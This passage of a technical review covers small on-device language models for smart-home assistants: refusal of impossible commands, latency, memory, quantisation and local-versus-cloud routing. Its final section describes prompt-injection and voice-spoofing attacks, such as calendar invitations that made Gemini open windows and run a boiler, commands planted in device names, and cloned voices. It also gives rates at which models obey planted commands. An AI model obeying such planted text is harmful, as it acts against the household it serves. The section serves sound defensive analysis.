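| 5.5 | 55.1 | 65.8 |
| 35 | 43.6 | 48.8 |
| 135 | 26.4 | 44.5 |

In the largest home, looking up details raised the score by 18 points. But each lookup requires running the model again, which may make the user wait longer. The larger homes also had more complicated layouts, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the list's length.

Shortening the list automatically can remove information the model needs. Li and colleagues used a search program to select the rooms most relevant to each instruction and gave the model only those. For about three quarters of the single-device instructions, the selected text contained none of the necessary information. Scores fell on possible instructions and rose on impossible ones, as one would expect when the right device is missing. The model may have seemed better at refusing only because it had less to act on. A fixed list chosen by the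 owner, as Home Assistant recommends, doesn't carry this risk.

Masood and colleagues keep every device available but divide the choice into steps. Their system, Trail, first asks a model for the room, then for a device in that room, and finally for an operation. With 10 rooms, 5 devices in each and 4 operations per device, the three steps have 10 + 5 + 4 = 19 options in total, compared with 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 for a single choice.

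The model doesn't write text at any of these steps. It gives a probability to each option, including "none", and the system multiplies the probabilities of the best real options:

confidence = p(room) × p(device) × p(operation)

If the result falls below a threshold, the system refuses. With made-up probabilities and a threshold of 0.7, three requests might turn out as follows:

| Request | Room | Device | Operation | Confidence | Result |
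|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dim the living room lamp" | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.93 | Acts |
| "Dim the lamp" | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.52 | Refuses |
| "Dim the kitchen lamp", with no such lamp | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.04 | Refuses |

In the last row, "none" takes most of the probability at the device step, so the best real device in the kitchen gets only 0.05. The system can therefore refuse even though every option it offers is a real device, which addresses the problem that constrained decoding does not solve.

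On a test that changed the home and how its registry described it, Trail got 85.3% of requests right, compared with 69.8% for a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, the same size as the model inside Trail. On more ordinary requests, Trail had no advantage, scoring within 4 points of the best alternative. It also still misjudges vague settings. When asked to make a room at 21°C "a bit warmer", it set the thermostat to 26°C.

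A developer can raise the threshold to reduce over-actuation, but the assistant will then refuse more valid requests. The developer could also have the assistant ask a question instead of refusing with an error message, so that it responds to "Dim the lamp" with "Which lamp?"

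## Speed, memory and the choice between local and cloud models

A phone can generate a function call in about a second, but it may first need more than a minute to process a prompt containing a long list of devices. Prompt length therefore largely determines whether a local assistant feels quick, and the prompt also accounts for most of the cost of using a cloud model. In the one working home system that researchers have tested task by task, local models performed nearly as well as a large hosted model on everything except writing code.

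### Memory

A model's parameters take up

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

The 1.2 billion parameters of LFM2.5-1.2B take up 2.4 GB at 16 bits each and 600 MB at 4 bits. Liquid AI measured 719 MB of memory use for the 4-bit version on a Galaxy S25 Ultra phone. Part of the difference comes from scaling factors, which the 4-bit format stores alongside the parameters, and the rest is working memory.

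Working memory grows with the prompt. For every token it has read, a model keeps a set of numbers, so that it doesn't have to process the token again each time it writes a new one. This store is called the key-value cache, and its size is

cache = tokens × layers × numbers per layer × bytes per number

Take a small model with 28 layers that keeps 2,048 numbers per layer at 2 bytes each. The device-control prompt in Wactorz, the home-automation system that Kasnesis and colleagues tested, averages 28,122 tokens. For a prompt of that length, the cache would need

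28,122 × 28 × 2,048 × 2 ≈ 3.2 GB

This is more than five times the memory needed for the parameters of a 1.2-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Some newer designs, including Liquid AI's, save memory by keeping such a cache in only some of their layers.

### Reading the prompt and writing the call

A model runs in two phases. In prefill it reads the prompt, processing many tokens at once, so the speed depends mainly on how many calculations the chip can do per second. In decode it writes the output one token at a time. For each token the chip has to fetch nearly all the parameters from memory, so the speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second:

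prefill time = prompt tokens / prefill speed

decode speed ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the model in memory

Liquid AI published these speeds, in tokens per second:

| Model | Hardware | Prefill | Decode | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Phone, main processor | 335 | 70 | 719 MB |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Phone, main processor | 181 | 40 | 1,306 MB |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Phone, neural processor | 4,391 | 82 | 0.9 GB |
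| LFM2.5-1.2B | Embedded board, neural processor | 2,143 | 53 | 0.9 GB |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Laptop, main processor | 2,975 | 116 | 856 MB |

The first two rows fit the second formula well. Multiplying decode speed by memory gives about 50 GB per second for LFM2.5-1.2B and 52 for Qwen3-1.7B, so the two models reach almost the same limit on the same phone despite their different sizes and designs.

A neural processor, a chip built for the arithmetic in neural networks, processes the prompt 13 times as fast as a phone's main processor but generates text only 17% faster. The two tests used different phones and different software, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere.

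Suppose the assistant has to read the Wactorz prompt and then write a call of 60 tokens. On the main processor, this takes

28,122 / 335 + 60 / 70 ≈ 84 + 0.9 ≈ 85 seconds

and on the neural processor

28,122 / 4,391 + 60 / 82 ≈ 6.4 + 0.7 ≈ 7 seconds

Nearly all of the wait is reading. A faster way of writing the call would save less than a second.

These figures are rough. The count of 28,122 tokens comes from Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 divides the same prompts into only 20,921 tokens, which would take the main processor 62 seconds, and a Liquid AI model would produce a different count. However, long prompts run slower than the published rates because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the length of the prompt.

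The same formula gives the maximum prompt length. If the user will wait two seconds for the model to read the prompt, the main processor can handle 670 tokens and the neural processor about 8,800.

### Three ways to shorten the reading

#### Keeping the fixed part

Most of the prompt is the same for every command. Software can save the key-value cache for that part so that the model reads only the new text. If the user's request adds 20 tokens, the main processor reads them in 0.06 seconds.

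An ordinary cache works only up to the first token that differs from the previous prompt. Wactorz puts the user's request before the device registry, so a cache could cover the standing instructions but not the registry. Moving the request to the end would make nearly the whole prompt reusable.

Changes in device state cause the same problem. If the list shows the living room lamp on at 80%, switching the lamp off changes the text, and the model has to reprocess everything after that point. A developer can put the states near the end of the prompt, or leave them out and give the model a function that looks them up.

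The cache takes up memory between commands, 3.2 GB in the example above, which is too much for many phones and most home hubs. The first command after a restart still takes the full time unless the software has saved the cache to storage.

#### Exposing fewer devices

Following Home Assistant's advice to expose fewer than 25 entities to a local model makes the assistant faster as well as more accurate. If each entry takes 25 tokens, 25 entities take 625, which a phone's main processor reads in under two seconds. The instructions and function definitions add to this, but they rarely change, so the software can cache them. However, the owner can't control the unexposed entities by voice.

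#### Retrieving only what is relevant

Software can also search for the relevant functions or devices before it assembles the prompt. Typically, a small separate model converts the request and each function definition into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, and the software picks the definitions whose numbers are closest to the request's. The main processor would take 45 seconds to read a hundred definitions of 150 tokens each, but 2.2 seconds to read the closest five.

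If the search misses the right function, the language model can't call it. In the HomeBench study, the search program left out the necessary information for about three quarters of single-device instructions. Searching also makes caching less effective, because each request puts a different set of definitions into the prompt. A reasonable compromise is to keep the definitions of the most common functions in the cached part of the prompt and search only for the rare ones.

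### What fewer bits cost

Quantisation saves memory and also speeds up decode, because the chip has less data to fetch for each token. It replaces each parameter with the nearest of a limited number of values. A 16-bit parameter has 65,536 possible values, an 8-bit parameter has 256 and a 4-bit parameter has only 16. The software usually handles parameters in small blocks, each with its own scale. In a block with steps of 0.1, a parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2 and one of 0.26 becomes 0.3. Each error is small, but every layer multiplies parameters by inputs and adds up thousands of the results, and the combined error can change which token is the most probable.

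Taheri and colleagues used their own prompt to measure the effect on function calling. The accuracy figures are percentages on the non-live part of the Berkeley leaderboard.

| Model | Memory, 16 bits | Memory, 4 bits | Accuracy, 16 bits | Accuracy, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B, no reasoning | 1.5 GB | 0.5 GB | 62.3 | 16.8 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, reasoning | 1.5 GB | 0.5 GB | 76.4 | 69.2 |
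| Qwen-3 4B, no reasoning | 8.0 GB | 2.5 GB | 91.9 | 91.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, reasoning | 8.0 GB | 2.5 GB | 94.1 | 93.5 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 7.7 GB | 2.5 GB | 74.9 | 48.2 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 8.6 GB | 3.3 GB | 81.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 24.3 GB | 8.1 GB | 91.3 | 69.0 |

Within the Qwen-3 family, the smallest model's score dropped sharply, while the 4-billion-parameter model's barely changed. But larger models can also lose ground, as Gemma-3 12B fell 22 points. The families differ so much that how developers trained or converted each model probably matters more than its size.

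Taheri and colleagues conclude that written reasoning works as a kind of error correction that makes up for the lost precision. Only the results for Qwen-3 0.6B really support this. The Qwen-3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters lost less than 3 points even without reasoning, so reasoning had little to correct. The models with the other large losses, Gemma-3 and Phi-4 Mini, come from different families, and nobody tested them both with and without reasoning.

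For a fixed amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits can score higher than a smaller one at 16 bits. Qwen-3 1.7B at 4 bits takes up 1.4 GB and scores 80.5% without reasoning. Qwen-3 0.6B at 16 bits takes up slightly more and scores 62.3%.

#### The Aalborg home-assistant study

Fine-tuned models can lose accuracy too. In *On-Device LLMs for Home Assistant* (2025), Birkmose, Reece and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models at Aalborg University on about 33,000 synthetic home commands. Each model wrote the action, the device and a spoken reply in one piece of JSON. An answer counted as correct only if both the action and the device matched exactly. The times in the last column are for the 8-bit versions running on four processor cores with 8 GB of memory.

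| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 98.8 | 98.4 | 81.7 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 96.9 | 96.5 | 90.7 | 10.3 |

Reducing precision from 16 to 8 bits barely lowered the models' scores. Reducing it to 4 bits lowered the smaller model's score by 17 points and the larger model's by 6. At 4 bits, the smaller model scored below a simple classifier that used no language model. The classifier scored 84.0%, but on an easier test that left out requests for several actions.

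The spoken replies stayed fluent. The 4-bit version of the smaller model scored highest on similarity to the reference reply, at 0.88 compared with 0.84 for the 16-bit version. An owner can't judge a compressed model by its spoken replies, because it may say "Sure, turning on the living room light" and name a different light in the command.

Testing with real users' commands affected accuracy as much as quantisation did. Ten people aged 23 to 69 wrote 81 commands, some incomplete or ambiguous. The smaller model got 84.0% of these right and the larger one 86.4%. On 60 requests for unfamiliar devices or actions, they got 80.0% and 86.7%. The smaller model thus lost the small lead it had on synthetic commands, where its near-perfect score overstated how well it would do in a home.

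Storing the models at 8 bits instead of 16 shortened the average time by only 5% to 12%. If memory bandwidth had been the limit, halving the data should have nearly doubled the decode speed. Using fewer bits makes a model faster only if the software can calculate with them efficiently, and here the software may have spent the time it saved converting the numbers back to a format the processor could use.

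### Delays in working systems

Kasnesis and colleagues timed each kind of model call that Wactorz makes. A direct command such as "turn off the TV" requires two calls. In the first, a model reads a prompt of about 500 tokens and classifies the request. In the second, it reads the whole device registry and writes the device calls. The table gives average times in seconds. The local models ran on the study's powerful NVIDIA machine.

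| Model | Classifying the request | Writing device calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Gemma4 E4B | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| Gemma4 12B | 0.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemma4 26B | 0.4 | 10.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (hosted) | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (hosted) | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Every local model was faster than both hosted models with the short prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 took 2.1 seconds, including network time, to produce a single label. The order nearly reversed with the long prompt. Gemma4 12B, the most accurate local model for device control, took more than four times as long as Claude Sonnet 5.

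Gemma4 26B is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. It was faster than the 12-billion-parameter version because it uses only about 4 billion per token, but all 26 billion still have to fit in memory.

These times leave out speech recognition and synthesis, as does the 13 seconds that the FunctionGemma demonstration on a Pixel phone took for a typed request. A complete assistant has to add both, plus the silence it waits for at the end of the command, so 10 seconds for the language model alone is already too slow for turning on a light.

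Kasnesis and colleagues did not measure energy, but a rough estimate is possible. If a phone draws 5 watts while it runs the model, the 85-second command from the earlier example uses

5 × 85 = 425 joules ≈ 0.12 watt-hours

This is about 0.6% of a 19-watt-hour battery, so 20 commands a day would use 12%. With a prompt of 625 tokens, the same 20 commands would use less than half a percent. For a computer that runs at home all day, the energy used while idle matters more than the energy used to process commands. One that idles at 20 watts uses 0.48 kilowatt-hours a day, even if nobody speaks to it.

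### Fixed rules, then a local model, then the cloud

Many common commands don't need a language model. Home Assistant's built-in agent matches them against sentence templates in far less time than a model takes to process its prompt. It therefore makes sense to try the templates first, then a local model, and a cloud model only if both fail.

With made-up but plausible numbers, suppose the rules take 0.1 seconds and settle 70% of requests. A local model takes 3 seconds and settles another 25%, and a cloud model takes 4 seconds for the last 5%. The average delay is

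0.1 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.2 seconds

The design makes ordinary commands fast, but an unusual request that passes through all three takes 7.1 seconds, longer than sending it straight to the cloud would take.

Home Assistant has offered the first part of this since about the beginning of 2025. Its *Speech-to-Phrase brings voice home* (2025) describes a setting called "prefer handling commands locally", which tries the built-in agent before passing a command to a language model. The developers had noticed that many easy commands were going to the models. Home Assistant's *Create a personality with AI* recommends the setting to people who care more about a quick response than about hearing every reply in the character they gave their assistant.

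Fixed automations and Home Assistant's built-in agent can start simple conversations without a language model. Home Assistant gives the example of a system that asks what music to play during dinner, mentions that the garage door is open and offers to close it. Later it asks whether to turn off the air conditioning and open the windows, because the air outside is cooler. Rules are enough for this because the system asks the questions, so the likely answers are roughly known in advance.

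The handover from rules to a model doesn't always work as users expect. In *Conversation agent ignoring "Prefer handling locally"*, a Home Assistant user reports that the built-in agent alone answered a question about the attic temperature correctly and at once. With a language model added and "Prefer handling locally" switched on, the answer took 30 seconds and was wrong. Tobias, in *Voice Pipeline, command isn't processed locally*, described a similar fault, and another user replied that a command may go to the model if it isn't the first message in a conversation. Such a rule helps with follow-ups like "turn it back on", which make no sense without the earlier messages, but it also slows down commands that need no context.

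In *Why "Prefer handling commands locally" increases the time from ~2.5s to ~52s?*, another user reported that the setting raised the delay from about 2.5 seconds to about 52. One suggested cause was slow matching in the user's language. These are single reports from people with a problem, so they can't show how common such faults are, but they are reason enough for an owner to time the whole chain after switching the setting on.

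Deciding when to pass a request from a local model to the cloud is harder than deciding when to pass it from rules to a model. A template either matches or doesn't, so the software can detect when the rules have failed. A small model that picks the wrong lamp still produces a valid call, so the software gets no signal that it should use a better model. One remedy is to pass on requests when the small model's confidence is low. Another is to train a small model to sort requests, as Google DeepMind suggests for FunctionGemma. Both methods can send a request to the wrong model.

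### Which tasks to send to the cloud

Wactorz avoids that decision by assigning a model to each kind of task in advance. Its software always identifies the next task as classifying a request, operating a device, planning an automation or writing code, so it needs no extra model to choose. The drawback is that an unusually hard device command still goes to the model assigned to ordinary ones.

The system has five kinds of task. Two are classification, and the third is writing device calls. The other two are planning an automation and then writing any Python code it needs, which models do when someone asks for a lasting rule, such as a message whenever the front door opens. The next table gives the results of six arrangements on the 280 test cases.

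| Arrangement | Accuracy (%) | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.4 | $12.13 |
| Planning and code on Claude Sonnet 5, the rest local | 93.9 | $2.15 |
| Planning and code on Claude Haiku 4.5, the rest local | 92.5 | $0.56 |
| Everything local, best model for each task | 91.8 | $0 |
| Everything local, Gemma4 26B only | 90.7 | $0 |
| Everything on Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.6 | $3.06 |

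If Claude Sonnet 5 handles every request, device commands account for 81% of the cost, because each one includes the whole device registry. Each command costs 8.5 cents, so a household that gives 20 a day would spend $1.70. The same commands would cost about 43 cents a day with Claude Haiku 4.5. Nearly all of the cost is for input, so a shorter registry would lower the bill almost in proportion.

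Choosing the best local model for each task gained only 1.1 points over using Gemma4 26B for every task, a difference of three cases out of 280. Kasnesis and colleagues chose the best models using the same cases on which they scored the combination, so the real gain may be smaller. Keeping the four models ready takes about 25 GB at 4 bits, compared with 13 GB for Gemma4 26B alone. The single model looks like the better choice for most owners.

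The hosted models were clearly ahead only on code. Kasnesis and colleagues compared the local Gemma4 26B with the hosted Claude Sonnet 5 and counted the cases that only one of them got right. For code, there were ten such cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 got all of them right (p = 0.002). The local model's mistakes were mostly in a few unfamiliar parts of the Wactorz programming interface, such as reading a sensor over a sliding window of time. For planning, Gemma4 26B alone was right in seven cases and Claude Sonnet 5 alone in five, so there is no sign that hosting helped. For device commands, Claude Sonnet 5 was right in all five cases on which they differed. With so few cases, that could still be chance (p = 0.062), but it would be rash to treat the two models as equal.

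Based on the published scores, using Claude Sonnet 5 only for the code and Gemma4 26B for the planning would give 265 correct cases, or 94.6%, for $0.42. Kasnesis and colleagues did not list this arrangement, but it would be slightly more accurate than using hosted models for both tasks, at a fifth of the cost.

#### The same comparison in a real building

Kasnesis and colleagues compared three of these arrangements in their live trial. They counted a case as a success if the requested effect happened, nothing else changed and the reply was true.

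| Arrangement | Direct commands | Automations | All, without system faults | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything hosted | 25 of 26 | 15 of 20 | 39 of 43 | $2.47 |
| Planning and code hosted | 24 of 26 | 15 of 20 | 39 of 43 | $0.70 |
| Everything local | 24 of 26 | 12 of 20 | 35 of 43 | $0 |

The fourth column excludes three cases in which Wactorz itself caused the failure. Using hosted models only for planning and code worked as well as using them for everything, at 28% of the cost. Running everything locally failed four more cases, all of them automations.

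The sample is small, and the person judging the results knew which arrangement was running, so a difference of one or two cases means nothing.

The hosted arrangement did worse in one case. When asked to turn off the living room lights in two minutes, Claude Sonnet 5 classified the request as conversation, and nothing happened. Both arrangements with a local classifier handled the request correctly.

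Wactorz also used fixed rules for several automation requests, matching them to ready-made recipes and setting up the automations without having any model write code. A real home may therefore need the hosted model less often than the test suggests, especially since people switch lights far more often than they create automations.

### Siri, Gemini, Alexa and Home Assistant in late 2026

#### Apple

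Apple describes two models that run on its devices. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time.

The larger model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, is designed around the bandwidth limit. At 4 bits, its 20 billion parameters would take up 10 GB, most of the memory in a current iPhone. Apple keeps them in flash storage and loads only the groups of parameters the model needs into memory. An ordinary mixture of experts picks new groups for every token, and flash is far too slow for that. AFM 3 Core Advanced therefore picks its groups while processing the prompt and changes them only occasionally as it generates the response.

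The rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, also uses three server models. The most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud and is meant for complex reasoning and long tasks with function calls. Apple developed the whole family with Google. The two companies had announced in January that the models would build on Gemini (Google, 2026). The Next Web reports that the Gemini-based server model has 1.2 trillion parameters, but Apple's own description does not include this figure. The Next Web also reports that simple tasks stay on the device and harder ones go to the servers.

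Even when a server model does the reasoning, part of the work stays local. When it announced Siri AI, Apple (2026) said that the index of the user's content and the catalogue of app actions run entirely on the device. Apple also says that its servers do not store personal data and that outside experts can check this.

Christoffel (2026) reported in *Siri AI is available on newer Apple devices only* that Siri AI had reached users by late September, but only on newer devices. Apple's list of supported devices starts with the iPhone 15 Pro and doesn't include the HomePod, its home speaker. The larger local model needs even newer hardware, such as an iPhone 17 Pro or a recent Mac with at least 12 GB of memory. At launch, Apple didn't offer Siri AI on any device in China, or on the iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch in the European Union.

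In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) judged Siri AI's models weaker than its competitors' but considered its access to the user's apps and data an advantage no rival could match. This is plausible for function calling, because an assistant with a weaker model and the right functions can do things that a better model without them cannot.

#### Google

Google's home assistant appears to process language in data centres. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists the first Google Home and Home Mini speakers as compatible, and their hardware is much too old to run the assistant's language model. Google's *Gemini for Home* reports more than 800 million connected devices, which Google reaches through Matter or the manufacturers' own cloud services. When Google uses a manufacturer's service, a command to switch on a lamp travels to Google, then to the manufacturer, then back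 to the house.

Slow responses have been a problem. On 28 April, Google (2026) announced that lights and plugs would respond up to 1.5 seconds faster after changes to how it processes commands and home layouts. In May, it made further changes and moved the assistant to Gemini 3.1. CE Pro's *Google Gemini Update Highlights the Challenges LLMs Can Face in Smart Homes* suggests that the delay came from the language model's processing time, but Google has not confirmed this. The mention of home layouts would fit the pattern in Wactorz, where reading the building's description took most of the time.

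Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and more* that the faster commands had reached all early-access users by 25 November. The same update fixed a fault in which Gemini forgot the conversation and could fail to turn the living room lights back on just after the user had turned them off. Google plans to retire the older Google Assistant from home devices in August 2027, after which owners of Google speakers will depend on Gemini for these commands.

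#### Amazon

Birkmose and colleagues noted in 2025 that Amazon, Google and Apple typically recognised speech and worked out the user's intent on their servers. Alexa+ also runs its language models in Amazon's data centres. An Echo speaker listens for its wake word locally and sends what follows to the cloud.

#### Home Assistant

According to Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025), owners can add a language model to the built-in agent for more open-ended requests. They can choose a cloud company's model or run one on a computer in the house with the program Ollama. They choose speech recognition and synthesis separately.

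A fully local voice assistant can now run on a single board. Arduino Project Hub's *Domuno* (2026), a hobby project from November, runs Whisper for speech recognition, a Qwen language model and the Pocket TTS speech synthesiser on an Arduino VENTUNO Q to control Home Assistant.

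## Commands that do not come from the user

A voice assistant can correctly understand and carry out a command that nobody in the home gave. The command may come from a television, a recording or a text that the assistant reads. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) sent calendar invitations that led Google's Gemini to open windows and switch on a boiler. Small models differ widely in how often they obey such planted text. In a large test on 15 open models, one defence stopped every attack but also halved the share of ordinary tasks that the models completed.

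### Where false commands enter

| Source | Example | What accepts it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheard speech | A film character says the wake word and "turn off the lights" | The wake-word detector, then the language model | Neither can tell whom the speaker is addressing |
| Deceptive sound | Somebody plays a recording of the owner's voice | The wake-word detector and the speech recogniser | Both match patterns in sound, whatever produced it |
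| Text the assistant reads | A stranger's calendar invitation contains a command | The language model | The user's request and the stranger's text share one prompt |

A wake-word detector responds to a phrase, so a film character can trigger it as well as the user can. The speech recogniser then transcribes whatever follows, and an ordinary transcript doesn't record who spoke or to whom. The language model therefore receives the same text whether the user or a film character says "turn off the lights". The recogniser can also transcribe speech from a bystander or a television after the user says the wake word, for example while the user pauses to think.

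Children are a different case because a child who asks the assistant to unlock the front door is addressing it and means the request. Every step works as designed, but the system lacks a rule about who may unlock the door.

An attacker can try to fool a voice assistant by playing a recording of the owner or synthesising the owner's voice, which no longer takes much skill. *Audio2Tool* used cloned voices just to produce test requests. Security researchers have also operated commercial assistants with sounds that people nearby could not hear. Native audio models add another way to attack an assistant because they take instructions directly from sound. Nassi and colleagues cite experiments in which instructions encoded in audio made such models misbehave, and these models do not have to produce a transcript that someone could check.

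An attacker can plant text in a message, calendar entry, web page or device name that the language model will read. If the model treats this text as an instruction, that is a prompt injection. Special tokens in the prompt mark which text came from the user and which came from a function. The model has learned to treat the two differently, but its design does not guarantee that it will.

Sound has to reach the microphone, but an invitation can be sent from anywhere, and Nassi and colleagues needed only the victim's email address to send one. Device names can also carry commands, though this route is less obvious. The assistant reads a message only when a request calls for it, but many assistants put the device list into the prompt for every command, so a name chosen by a guest or a manufacturer reaches the model each time.

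### Telling a command from the television

*PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software can tell genuine commands from other speech, sights and sounds in a home. Two researchers acted out scenes in a residence with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. For each of 17 video clips, a system received a proposed action, such as turning off a light, and had to execute it, block it or ask the user.

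A system should not act in 14 of the 17 clips. In these, people talked to each other, a screen showed or played something that resembled a command, or somebody held a yoga pose that looked like a fall. It should act in the other three, two of which contained a spoken command and one of which showed a real fall. The next table shows the number of clips in which each system acted, with ranges where the researchers tried several versions.

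| System | No action needed (14 clips) | Action needed (3 clips) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors | 14 | 3 |
| Vision model | 0–1 | 0 |
| Vision model with a speech transcript | 4 | 0 |
| Audio-visual model | 0–1 | 0 |
| Several models combined | 0–1 | 0–1 |

The result for the simple detectors follows partly from the test's design. Zhang and colleagues noted what a wake-word, pose or on-screen-text detector would do in each scene, without running one, and every scene contained a cue that such a detector responds to. The 14 out of 14 result therefore confirms that simple rules fail on these scenes, but it doesn't show how often a real detector makes mistakes in a home.

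The models' zeros also need explaining. The vision model received no sound, so it had no access to the spoken commands without a transcript. Adding one made it act wrongly in four clips, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noisy transcription. The audio-visual model, with 7 billion parameters, asked the user in all three clips that called for action. Asking is acceptable when the model is in doubt, but it also asked in most of the other clips. When the researchers repeated one version of the test five times with random variation, the decision changed in 16 of the 17 clips.

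A program that blocked everything would get 14 of the 17 clips right, or 82%, and none of the models beat that. Giving the same answer every time also earned points in the Wactorz test, where Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 34% by always returning an empty list.

Seventeen clips can show very little. A model that handled 60% of genuine commands correctly would still fail all three about 6% of the time:

0.4³ = 0.064

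A model that acted wrongly in a fifth of the other scenes would get through all 14 without a mistake about 4% of the time:

0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044

Testing more models on the same clips doesn't solve this, because an unusually difficult clip may be too hard for all of them. For example, all nine versions with a model missed the real fall, but the clips included only one. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending each decision to whichever system suits it. They calculate that a perfect choice between the detectors and the vision model would get 16 clips right, but nobody has built a program to make that choice.

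### Checking who is speaking, and to whom

Speaker verification compares the voice in a command with voices that the household has recorded in advance. A neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice. Software then measures how closely the new list, u, matches a stored one, v, for instance with

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The assistant accepts the command if the similarity passes a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects the owner more often. Short commands give the software little to compare, and noise or a cold changes how the voice sounds.

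The check is useful against accidents. With made-up error rates, suppose it accepts 2% of other people's commands and rejects 5% of the owner's. If the television triggers the assistant with a plausible command twice a week, about two of these commands a year will get through:

2 × 52 × 0.02 ≈ 2

An owner who gives 20 commands a day would have to repeat one of them each day.

Speaker verification is much less effective against deception. A good recording of the owner matches the owner's stored voice, so the assistant also needs a separate detector for recorded and synthetic speech. A clone made with a newer synthesiser may get past a detector trained on speech from older ones. An assistant that accepts only known voices also won't turn on a light for a guest, such as a babysitter.

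The check also cannot determine whether the owner is talking to the assistant. *PromptShield Home* includes a pair of scenes that contrasts a person talking to themselves with a real command, and the voice does not help to distinguish them. A separate model can estimate whom the speaker is addressing from wording, tone, gaze or whether another person answers. Seven of the 14 no-action clips tested whether a model could tell if speech was meant for the assistant. The vision model got nearly all of the no-action clips right, but it also acted on none of the genuine commands, so its results are weak evidence that it could recognise the difference. In a car, a button on the steering wheel avoids most of the problem, but the assistant is then no longer hands-free.

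### Obedient models and planted commands

Developers train small models to follow the instructions in a prompt, and a planted command becomes one of those instructions. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of how web content can make a model leak data, a model that followed instructions perfectly would carry out planted ones exactly as written.

This is true only if "instructions" means any text that sounds like an instruction. A model that did only what the user asked would read out the invitation, including the planted command, and leave the windows shut. But a typical training example for function calling contains a single request, from the user, so the model gets no practice at ignoring commands from anyone else.

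*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) measured how often 15 open models obey commands planted in the text they read during a task. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. The next table gives results for ten of the models without any defence. The last column is based on 929 combinations of a task and a planted command.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Planted commands carried out (%) |
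|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 38.1 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 49.5 | 8.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 81.4 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.5 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 33.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.4 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 90.7 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 93.8 | 12.3 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 72.2 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6 | 3.6 |

Within the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, larger models obeyed more planted commands. Gemma 4 12B obeyed the most of all 15 models, although it was the most accurate local model for device control in the Wactorz test. Gemma 4 E2B obeyed only 6 of 929 planted commands, but it had operated a device in response to 87% of impossible requests. Obeying planted commands and operating the wrong device when a request is impossible are evidently different weaknesses, so a developer has to test for both.

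A model's skill at following instructions only loosely predicts how often it obeys planted commands. Of the five models with IFBench scores from Liquid AI, the two Gemma models have the lowest scores and obeyed the fewest planted commands. But Qwen3.5 4B obeyed more planted commands than LFM2.5-2.6B or Qwen3.5 9B, even though its IFBench score is lower than either of theirs.

#### Results that point the other way

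*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that small models were the most likely to follow instructions planted in web pages. It tested 13 models on summarising real pages that contained 100 such instructions. Small models followed the planted text in 4.2% of runs, large open models in 1.2%, and medium-sized and closed models in 0.6%. Small models also pointed out the planted text least often, in 4.8% of runs compared with 25.1% for closed models.

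The two results are compatible if an attack has to succeed twice:

attack success = P(the model treats the text as an instruction) × P(it can carry the instruction out)

In the web test, the second probability was close to 1 because the model only had to change its summary. In AgentDojo, the model had to make the right function calls, which many small models can't do reliably even for the user. Opening a window takes one simple call, which good small models write well. AgentDojo's low figures for some small models may therefore understate the risk in a home, though nobody has tested this directly.

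The format of a web page also affected whether models followed an instruction planted in it. Small models did so in 8.0% of runs when they received the page as plain text. When the markup was included, it often showed that the page's author had hidden the instruction from human readers. Plain text is an obvious choice for a voice assistant because it keeps the prompt short, but it removes that clue.

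Other tests suggest that training matters more than size:

- Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested five sizes of Qwen2.5. Attack success rose from 32.1% at 0.5 billion parameters to 47.0% at 7 billion, then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 27.1%.
- *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) had models rank documents. Susceptibility mostly rose with size in Gemma 3 but varied irregularly in Qwen3, where the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did worst on one test, at 99.9%.
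- In *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), the best instruction follower of three Llama models was the most susceptible on every benchmark.
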